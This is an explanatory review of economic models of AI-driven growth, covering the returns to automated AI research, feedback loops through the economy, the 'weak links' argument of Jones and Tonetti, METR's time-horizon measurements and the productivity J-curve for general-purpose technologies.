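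The returns to research on AI software also seem to be above 1. The computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved every year, while the number of AI researchers has not quite doubled each year. On this evidence, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without new chips.

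That ratio alone doesn't show how much extra researchers speed up progress. A value of 5 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, or from a λ of 0.1 and a β of 0.02, and in the second case extra researchers barely help. λ could be that low if experiments have to run one after another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this point to AI research, where the usual reading of past growth rates may lead people to expect an explosion too soon.

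Another objection is that more researchers can't always make up for less capable ones. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible and distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Improving efficiency is like hiring more students, which doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

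*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reduces the balance of forces affecting AI progress to one number, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If the number is 0.5, each improvement in AI leads to another half as large, and the total gain is twice the original (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). At 0.9 the total is ten times the original, and at 1 or more the gains never fade. The number can fall over time as research gets harder, which can end a period of acceleration. Companies that share their improvements can pass 1 together even if none of them would alone.

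### Feedback through the whole economy

AI can also speed up its own development by making the economy richer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several such feedback loops. More output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers, who produce more output. AI workers also design better chips, so the same money buys more AI workers, and find better algorithms, so each chip can run more of them. Growth becomes explosive when the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of research, or equivalently, when a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

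Forethought's earlier, less mathematical *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimated the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production has the best odds but needs factories, so it would probably take longer to get going than the software loop.

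Davidson and colleagues find that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13 percent of tasks in every sector, including research. A rough calculation for semiconductors shows how the threshold can be so low. It assumes that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes chips 5 percent better. If AI does 13 percent of chip research, chips that are 1 percent better add about 0.13 percent to research effort, which eventually makes chips another 0.65 percent better. This loop alone provides about two thirds of the feedback needed for explosive growth, before counting software or investment.

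It also means the result depends heavily on the history of one unusual industry. Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. If chips became harder to improve, that multiple would shrink and the threshold would rise.

Automating 8 percent of tasks would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Raising that share to 13 percent would make growth explosive because the feedback loops reinforce each other, much as raising the reproduction number from 0.5 to 0.9 turns a doubling into a tenfold gain. Just above the threshold, though, output might still take many decades to explode.

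In the paper's most dramatic case, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else, and the model reaches a singularity, where output goes to infinity, within six years. Davidson and colleagues call this an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Both the 13 percent and the six years depend on the Cobb-Douglas production function, which rules out bottlenecks. If bookkeeping and ordering made up 13 percent of the work in a restaurant and AI did both, Cobb-Douglas implies that multiplying that work a millionfold would let the same cooks serve six times as many meals (1,000,000 to the power 0.13 is about 6). In a real restaurant, the cooks would run out of time long before that. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, and that the benefit of extra AI workers would trail off as "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly, limited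 output. They reply that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, which is a much more demanding condition than automating 13 percent of tasks once.

Nobody has measured whether the economy meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating this condition, with economic feedback included, as work still to do, along with measuring the returns to research when growth isn't steady. Existing estimates mostly come from decades of fairly steady growth, and growth during an explosion would be very different.

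Some of these economists have ties to the AI industry. Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, though he did this research at the University of Virginia. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Their equations are public, however, so critics can vary the assumptions and see how the results change.

### Automating production and automating research

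It is easy to assume that explosive growth needs AI that improves itself. Trammell and Korinek's review of the field shows that ordinary production could be enough. Suppose machines can do any job, including building more machines. Output is then

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each produces. If a machine makes enough in a year to build half of another, owners reinvest 60 percent of that and a tenth of the machines wear out, the stock grows by 20 percent a year. The machines don't have to get any better. If they do, growth accelerates, and the labour share goes to zero even faster.

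Trammell and Korinek add that this would probably happen eventually even without rapid progress in AI. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $2 million a year to run, while a worker earns $60,000. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes cheaper than the worker in about 180 years, or sooner with better AI.

The usual objection is that natural resources would limit growth. Land and raw materials earn less than 5 percent of income today, so Trammell and Korinek expect them to slow growth, but think it would be a long time before they stopped it. In their model, a fixed supply of land keeps growth from accelerating forever, but growth still settles at a very high rate. If technology improved by 1.3 percent a year, full automation would raise annual growth from about 2 percent to 26 percent, because the number of machines could increase without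 more workers.

The effects of automating research alone are harder to predict. Using Bloom's one-third estimate, Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run technological growth would rise from a third to a half of the rate of population growth, a modest increase. There could still be a burst of progress before growth settles at that rate. They estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers if the software were as capable and efficient as a brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now.

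Growth could be much faster if automated research worked better than human research has. An AI company can copy its best AI researcher, whereas a university that doubles its staff usually has to hire less able people. Very large AI systems might also combine ideas that no one person could hold in mind. But some knowledge comes only from making and using things, so even a million AI engineers would have to wait for a factory to produce its data. Companies might also invest less in research if a rival's AI could make each invention obsolete within weeks. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, partly automating research slows growth for a similar reason.

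They warn that economic statistics would give little warning of an explosion that began in research. If so, today's ordinary growth figures aren't much evidence against the theory, but it is also hard to test before the explosion happens.

### Why wages could rise or fall

Wages can rise even if the labour share falls. If output grows a hundredfold and the labour share drops from 60 percent to 6 percent, total wages still rise tenfold. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as locals, then once investment has caught up, wages end up about where they started. If their skills differ, locals gain as a group, although those who compete directly with the immigrants may lose.

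Wages can fall when robots draw investment away from workers. A manufacturer, for example, can buy either tools for its employees or robots that work alone. As the robots improve, it spends more of its money on them, leaving employees with fewer tools. When capital earns a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages there rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

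Scarce land makes the outlook for wages worse. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, both crowd onto the same land, landowners collect more of the income and wages eventually fall towards zero. Restrepo's zone without AI leaves out this possibility. However, wages fall this way only if robots are very close substitutes for people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines replace people, and it is currently about 1 or less. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if land earns 5 percent of income and all progress goes into machines, wages keep rising as long as the elasticity is below 20.

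Wages might also rise for years and then drop. While AI can do only some tasks, workers concentrate on the others, and cheap machine work makes their work more valuable. In a 2024 paper that the review covers, Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that wages rose as automation spread and then fell once machines could do everything. Trammell and Korinek consider the rise likely but say the fall depends on exactly how the last stage of automation happens. Workers could therefore infer very little about wages after full automation from a decade of good pay rises.

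Demand for human workers might survive in some services, such as childcare, sport and religious services, where customers may prefer a person. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after cars and motorboats replaced them for most purposes. Economists can't determine from theory how much people will pay for a human to provide these services.

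## Economists who expect remaining human tasks to slow growth

If the rest of the economy depends on work that machines can't do, that work limits how much everyone can produce. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built the most detailed model of this limit. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they argue that AI will speed up growth, but that "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly, will delay most of the acceleration for decades.

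The idea is older than the current boom. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, suggested that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Davidson and colleagues also took their way of looking at acceleration from this paper.

Neither economist thinks AI will stop improving. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and takes seriously the possibility that machines will do everything people can. He bases his doubts about the speed of change on history. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and neither electric light nor the internet changed that rate for long. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive,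 because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. The record is a good reason for caution, but none of those inventions could do every kind of work, so AI could still be different.

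### Why every task is essential

Jones and Tonetti treat output, Y, as the result of many tasks:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, Y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution across tasks, or how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The formula is much simpler when σ is 0.5:

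1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

Suppose 50 of a building company's 100 employees draw plans and the other 50 build houses. If each person does one unit of work, the number of houses, Y, is given by 1/Y = 1/50 + 1/50, so the company produces 25. If software then draws unlimited plans for free, the first 1/50 falls to zero and the company produces 50 houses. If the planners retrain as builders, it produces 100, four times as many as at the start. It can't produce more than that, however good the software becomes, and if all the builders leave, it produces nothing.

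If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, output is zero when any task is left undone, and it stays finite even when some tasks are done in unlimited amounts. Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent threshold assumes that σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), where output no longer has this upper limit.

Restrepo's model and Jones and Tonetti's model both treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within a single task. For example, a crane and a team of labourers can lift the same beam, so the company uses whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also consider tasks at which machines are useless.

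The building company's fourfold gain is an example of a general rule. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, output quadruples if the tasks that make up half of all costs become free. Software is only about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it free raises output by about 4 percent. As σ approaches zero, that gain falls to about 2 percent, the figure Jones gave for infinite software in a talk in May 2026.

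Jones and Tonetti reach 2 percent differently. They set σ at 0.5 but leave the freed workers out of the calculation, which changes the exponent to −σ/(1 − σ). This makes little difference for software and a large one for bigger shares of the economy. Here is what output is multiplied by in each case:

| Share of costs that becomes free | 2 percent | 33 percent | 50 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
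| σ = 0.3, freed workers add nothing | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| σ = 0.3, freed workers move | 1.03 | 1.78 | 2.7 | 72 |
| σ = 0.5, freed workers add nothing | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| σ = 0.5, freed workers move | 1.04 | 2.25 | 4 | 400 |

The 33 percent column roughly matches what Jones and Tonetti mean by automating all cognitive work. Labour earns two thirds of national income, and they assume half of that pays for work people could do remotely on a computer. With σ at 0.3, they find that infinitely productive AI would raise output by only about 18 percent. If the displaced office workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as anyone, the gain would be 78 percent. Many of them would do those jobs less well, so the true figure should lie somewhere in between.

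Both gains happen only once, and if spread over 20 years, the smaller would add a little under one percentage point to annual growth and the larger nearly three. The gain in the last column is also finite, but much larger. An economy in which people still did 5 percent of the work might be 72 times richer, though its growth would eventually stop accelerating.

### What automation did for past growth

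To find out how strongly weak links held back growth in the past, Jones and Tonetti split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that isn't automation. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was about −0.1 percent a year, capital's share averaged 35 percent and the lead was 3.6 percentage points. Together, these give the 1.2 percent productivity growth in the official data. In all the sectors studied, including farming, retail and computers, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people.

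Automating a task does not raise productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. Productivity rises later as the machine keeps improving, which the worker would not have done.

They also calculated that productivity growth from 1950 through 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if machines had kept improving but never taken over any new tasks. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950. As they improved at those tasks, their work would have become so cheap that it barely mattered to total output, while people would still have had to do the other two thirds. Past growth therefore depended on machines continuing to take over tasks, and by 2023 they did 81 percent of them.

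These results depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. When firms automate a task, its workers move to the remaining ones, which raises output per worker even if nobody has become better at anything. The assumption lets Jones and Tonetti calculate the minimum size of this effect. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which, with σ at 0.3, accounts for at least 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 percentage points, of annual productivity growth. The adjusted measure of labour productivity grew by only 2.3 percent a year, which leaves roughly no growth to attribute to people becoming better at their work.

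They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox. If tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, machines should take over the tasks on which people spend the most effort. This is plausible for arithmetic but less obvious for plumbing, which is hard for both people and machines.

The 1.7 percent figure is more worrying. No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to do it. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could have done in 1950, then estimated the fraction of each task that machines did in later years. They told it to use reputable empirical sources and ignore macroeconomic theory. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to estimate the error.

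If the tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Changing σ has less effect. Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 57 percent of productivity growth if σ is 0.1, and 134 percent if it is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The claim that automation drove most past growth is therefore fairly robust to errors in σ, but it depends heavily on an AI tool's estimates, which nobody has checked against a hand count.

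The results have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at at least 5 points instead of at least 3, and warned that the numbers would change.

### How slowly growth might explode

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop when they model the future. Automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and research makes machines able to take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model at two speeds.

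In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, the average person is 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the usual American rate, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Because growth starts so high, the dates are best read as showing how long these changes would take once machines everywhere began improving at the computer industry's pace.

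In his May talk, Jones presented newer simulations. The slow one barely changed, with growth of 2.6 percent compared with 2.5 percent in the March paper. The fast one, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", became considerably faster, with growth of 13 percent by 2040.

Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ (phi). It does the same job as p in the equation for self-improving AI, so growth keeps accelerating if it is above 1. A rough version is

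Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + a ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

where a is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For the private economy this is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1. For the computer industry, where a is about 4, it is just over 2.

The slow simulation is therefore very close to the line. If machines took over 1.8 percent of remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7, Φ would pass 1 and growth would eventually explode. But the wait is roughly

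1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × starting growth rate)

which in this case comes to about 2,000 years. For the computer industry's numbers it comes to 23 years, and the full simulation takes nearly 40. Anyone alive today should care much less about whether growth would eventually explode than about how fast machines take over new tasks.

The split of income between workers and owners of capital depends on what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share rises to 100 percent, as in Restrepo's model. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, capital's share falls to zero and workers end up with nearly all income, because unlimited machine work becomes almost worthless. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays a little above a third. In the slow simulation, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for the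 next 75 years, so growth data from that period could not be used to predict which outcome will follow.

Jones expects single jobs to follow the pattern that Korinek and Suh found for the whole economy. Automating even 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise wages, and he gives the example of radiologists, whose numbers and pay have both risen. Automating all of a job's tasks, as may happen with Uber driving, lowers wages.

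Jones also warns that weak links could bring harm sooner than benefits. Most links have to improve before people become much richer, but breaking one can cause a disaster. For example, someone might use an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system. He thinks the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year on AI safety, about a third of 1 percent of its output.

### What the model may leave out

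Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation. But he objects that nothing about it is particularly "AI", since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes that could make growth faster.

One change to the model is to let researchers choose which tasks to improve. In the model, a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task, whether or not that task limits the others. In a real economy, the few tasks that limited everything else would become extremely valuable, and companies would put their best researchers and AI systems to work on them.

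Jones and Tonetti could reply that companies have always had this incentive. Engineers spent the last 70 years trying to replace expensive labour, and the historical pace of 1.7 percent a year includes their successes. Jones gives driving as an example of a task that has been hard to automate. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the US military's research agency in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving, even though replacing them would be very profitable. The reply is weaker if AI makes targeted research much cheaper than it has ever been.

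Coey also suggests including digital workers in the model, with their numbers growing through investment. The total amount of each task done would then be the sum of the work done by machines, people and digital workers. The main drag on growth in the model is the slow growth of human labour. Digital workers might remove that drag, since companies could add more of them by buying chips.

In Jones and Tonetti's terms, though, a digital worker is another machine. A billion more of them would help very little if they could only do tasks that machines already did cheaply. Coey's version better captures AI's generality. Automating both welding and typing once required two inventions, whereas one AI model can learn bookkeeping, translation and programming. If many tasks become possible for machines at once, the steady historical pace could be a poor guide to the future.

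He also objects more broadly to using parameters fitted to the past. Jones and Tonetti use Bloom's one-third ratio for the returns to research, but AI could help scientists combine old ideas and choose better experiments. If the ratio rose to a half, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Even then, starting from 2 percent growth, the same rough formula puts the explosion more than a century away. Better research would have a limited effect unless machines also took over human tasks faster.

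The assumption that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year is easier to challenge, because Jones and Tonetti chose it "via introspection", to fit the low values in their data. This rate sets long-run growth if some tasks stay human forever. Coey points out that people often do tasks together with AI. If AI advice made electricians 3 percent more productive every year, the economy could grow at that rate even if robots never did any electrical work. Jones and Tonetti would probably split the job into two tasks, and however quickly AI found the fault, a person would still have to pull the cable.

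The order of tasks may also matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several in a row. Passing work between a person and a machine takes time, so a firm may let AI do a step at which a person has the advantage. An insurer whose AI reads a claim, checks the policy and calculates the payment gets little benefit if a person must approve the middle step. Once the AI is good enough at that step, the whole sequence speeds up. Gains can therefore come in jumps, and slow progress before a jump may not predict what comes next.

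Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to one of Jones's talks, disagrees with him mostly about timing. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical human by around 2030, and annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. After that, the blogger argues, σ hardly matters, because energy or something else replaces people as the weak link. Jones and Tonetti's own model would also produce growth like this if automation were fast enough, so the two sides can agree on nearly all the economics and still make very different forecasts for the coming decades.

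### How easily one task replaces another

Jones and Tonetti cite only indirect estimates of σ. Economists usually measure how easily capital replaces labour across a whole firm or economy. When wages rise, a firm can rely less on the tasks that people do, and it can also give some of those tasks to machines. The usual estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first, so these estimates are an upper limit for σ.

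Those estimates vary. One large review of the literature argues for an average of 0.3, Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3, though a newer version of their paper uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor. By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67.

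The choice of σ greatly affects the projected gain. If a third of all costs became free and the freed workers moved to other tasks, output would rise by 78 percent with σ at 0.3 and would more than triple with σ at 0.67. Conversable Economist reports that, in the published version of Jones's essay, replacing half of all economic inputs would raise output by 19 percent. A low σ would explain this figure, since the formula without moving workers gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2 but a doubling of output when σ is 0.5.

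Jones and Tonetti offer more evidence that σ is below 1. The share of American business income that went to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3 percent. Businesses used vastly more computing, but its price fell faster than their use grew. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

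This evidence is persuasive about the computers of the last 25 years, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because those computers couldn't hold a conversation or write their own programs. For research itself, estimates in the same survey of parameters in *Efficiency vs Capability* range from no substitution between computing and researchers to easy substitution, so economists can't yet say how strongly the human part of AI research would slow the rest.

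### Long tasks and the judgement they require

If AI is taking over human tasks unusually fast, the change should appear first in software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long skilled people need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every four months on METR's original tasks. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

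If the 12-hour time horizon that Huxiu reports for Astra kept doubling at that speed, AI would manage year-long projects before the end of the decade. The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The time horizons are much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

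But a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

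Under the weak-link argument, the tasks that AI does badly matter more than the ones it does well. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but there are no set answers for checking whether a model has chosen a good research direction.

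AI models also appear to handle shorter tasks in everyday work inside AI companies than the benchmark suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A model predicted to complete a 33-hour task could reliably complete only about an hour of OpenAI's work.

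Newsroom America also mentions an earlier METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Even an effect that large would fit either view. With σ near zero, the weak-link formula gives a doubling if AI has reduced the effort needed for half the work to zero, and allows no further speedup until AI takes over some of the other half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other things that could hold back AI research, including data and the computing power needed to run experiments and train models.

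### Untested hypotheses and missing robots

Scientific research outside AI could have a similar weak link. In a 2025 paper that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that the steps AI can't improve would limit how much AI speeds up discovery.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, identifies validation as such a step. It predicts that AI agents will produce many new ideas that scientists will then have to check. A sample this small, from one company, can't show how serious the problem is, but the finding may be more credible because it goes against the commercial interest of a company that sells AI.

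How much the remaining human tasks slow growth depends largely on whether workers can move to them when AI frees up their time. A chemist who saves several hours a week on reading and writing could spend them in the laboratory. But if the experiment needs a machine that another group has booked for three months, the extra hours don't help much. Science could still be advancing even if untested hypotheses pile up. Scientists might be testing more hypotheses than before, even if they come up with new ones faster than they can test them, and they might be choosing better ones to test.

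Laboratory work is partly physical, so robots are the most important uncertainty. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can already learn about as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing, which leaves fairly ordinary hardware engineering, and cites research systems that have learned dexterous manipulation. Electrical work is harder for a robot than tying a shoelace in a laboratory, because electricians work in walls that nobody has mapped and a mistake can start a fire. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, which shows that machines can do difficult physical work in public, but it took a long time to get from demonstrations to a service.

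### What each side should expect to see

The most direct test would be to count automated tasks again. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did about 19 percent of tasks in 2023. By 2050 that share would fall to 12 percent at the historical pace of automation, or to about 6 percent at the computer industry's pace. The case for slow growth would be much weaker if human raters repeated the count in 2030 and found a pace of at least 4 percent a year in construction, care and retail as well as software. A burst of automation limited to office work would still be consistent with the weak-link view.

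Growth figures could show which of the two simulations is more accurate within 15 years, since one puts growth near 2 percent in 2040 and the other puts it at 10 percent or more. Slow growth would support Jones and Tonetti most strongly if AI had already taken over most cognitive work by then. If it hadn't, growth could equally be slow because firms were slow to reorganise.

Computing's share of national income is another useful measure. A climb from 3 percent to 20 or 30 percent that continued after the construction boom ended would suggest that compute was replacing the economy's other inputs, as Restrepo expects. A small rise would prove little, because the share also rose in the 1990s before falling again. If AI became far better and cheaper while the share stayed in single digits, its economic effect would resemble that of earlier computers.

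Pay could also give an early sign of whether the weak-link view is right. If cognitive work becomes cheap and physical work remains essential, electricians and nurses should earn more relative to analysts and programmers, at least until enough people retrain. If electricians' pay fell while demand for wiring boomed, that would be harder to reconcile with this view, particularly if robots had started doing the wiring.

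## Why general-purpose technologies take time to raise productivity

Growth could stay slow for decades even if AI learned to do nearly every task, because firms would still have to reorganise around it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory behind this expectation in a 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?*, with steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors in mind.

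A general-purpose technology is widely used, improves steadily and prompts further inventions. One explanation for the delay in productivity gains is that they depend on those further inventions. A faster chip does little for a hospital until somebody writes software that analyses scans, and that software then makes it worth designing an even faster chip.

### Inventors and users who wait for each other

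Suppose an AI developer could spend $60 million making a model reliable enough to settle insurance claims, and an insurer could spend $60 million rebuilding its claims department around that model. The two investments together would bring in $200 million, for a profit of $80 million. But if only one company invests, it loses its $60 million, so both may wait and the project may never start. Bargaining can also prevent the project. If the developer expects the insurer to keep three quarters of the $200 million, it has no reason to invest, because it would spend $60 million to get $50 million.

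Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also point out that users don't take into account how their purchases benefit other users. For example, a hospital group might sensibly decline to spend $10 million on an AI records system that would save it $8 million. But its orders would have helped pay for better chips and models, which might have been worth $1 million to each of five other industries. The economy therefore misses out on $13 million of benefits that would have cost $10 million.

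"General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?" concludes that ordinary market dealings between a technology's developers and the industries that use it may produce innovation that is "too little, too late". Large buyers with predictable needs can help, as the American military did when it bought early semiconductors. The same problem may help explain why OpenAI asked for guaranteed demand for American-made chips, since a chip maker and its future customers may each be waiting for the other to commit.

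Companies are already building AI data centres ahead of demand, so the insurer has less reason to worry about whether the computing power will be available, but it still has to spend its own $60 million.

### Why output can fall first

Reorganising also takes people away from production. Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg built a growth model around this in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994). In the model, a new generation of technology has little effect until people have developed enough complementary inputs, such as the machines and software that use it. Output and productivity grow slowly or fall during that work, and growth picks up only afterwards.

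In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each make one unit a year with an old technology. Eight of them then spend five years developing what a new technology needs. Output drops to 92 units a year, so anyone who judged the new technology in its fourth year would see only losses. After the five years, all 100 workers return to production and make 125 units a year. The economy has lost 40 units in total, which it recovers in less than two years.

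Helpman and Trajtenberg thought the history of electrification, and perhaps of computers, fitted this pattern. They simulated the model under many different assumptions, so it explains how a slump can happen but gives no standard length for one.

Sectors also adopt a technology at different times. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) found that gradual adoption produces a series of these cycles, one for each sector, before sustained growth begins. That makes the slumps hard to see in national statistics. If ten sectors of equal size reorganised one after another and each temporarily lost 8 percent of its output, national output would be only 0.8 percent lower at any time, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary weak year.

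### The productivity J-curve

When a firm reorganises around a new technology, much of its spending goes into intangible capital, such as new processes and staff training, and official statistics miss a lot of it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that these statistics can therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

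Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten of them to spend two years redesigning its processes around the system. During that time, the other 90 make 90 units a year. The redesign is valuable, but nobody buys it, so it doesn't count as output, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If statisticians counted the redesign at what it cost, output would still be 100 units a year.

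In the third year the ten return to their old jobs, and the better processes add five units a year. The firm makes 105 units, so its measured productivity jumps by nearly 17 percent. That jump is also misleading, because the five extra units are the return on the 20 worker-years the firm invested in the redesign. If other investments of that size also bring in five units a year, total factor productivity hasn't changed.

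The dip would look exactly the same if the redesign were a waste of time:

| Units produced | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The redesign works | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| The redesign fails | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| The firm never tries | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A dip in productivity therefore doesn't show whether a technology is succeeding slowly or failing. The recovery is weak evidence too, because productivity also rises by 11 percent in the third year at the firm whose redesign fails, when its ten workers return to production. To judge the technology, we need to know whether productivity ends up higher than it would have been without it, and nobody can observe that alternative directly in a real economy.

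The J-curve also makes it too easy to defend a disappointing technology, because supporters can read low productivity as a sign of heavy investment and high productivity as a sign of success. To test their claim, economists need separate evidence of the investment, such as how much staff time firms spend on redesigning work. If firms were spending almost no time on this, flat productivity would more likely mean that they hadn't started adapting to the technology.

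Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the missing investment from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its buildings and equipment, some of the difference probably reflects intangible capital. After adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software, they find that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than in official measures. If that gap had opened evenly over 30 years, the official figures would have understated growth by about half a percentage point a year. But this method works badly in a bubble, when investors may pay a lot for intangible capital that doesn't exist, and that is a serious weakness in applying it to AI companies today.

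### The case that AI fits the category

This applies to AI only if it is a general-purpose technology. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI, which produces things like text, code and images, is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb made workplaces safer and easier to see in, but its direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had one. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, raised growth repeatedly because it kept improving and led to new products and new kinds of factory. The microscope is what economists call an invention in the method of invention, because it made research more productive.

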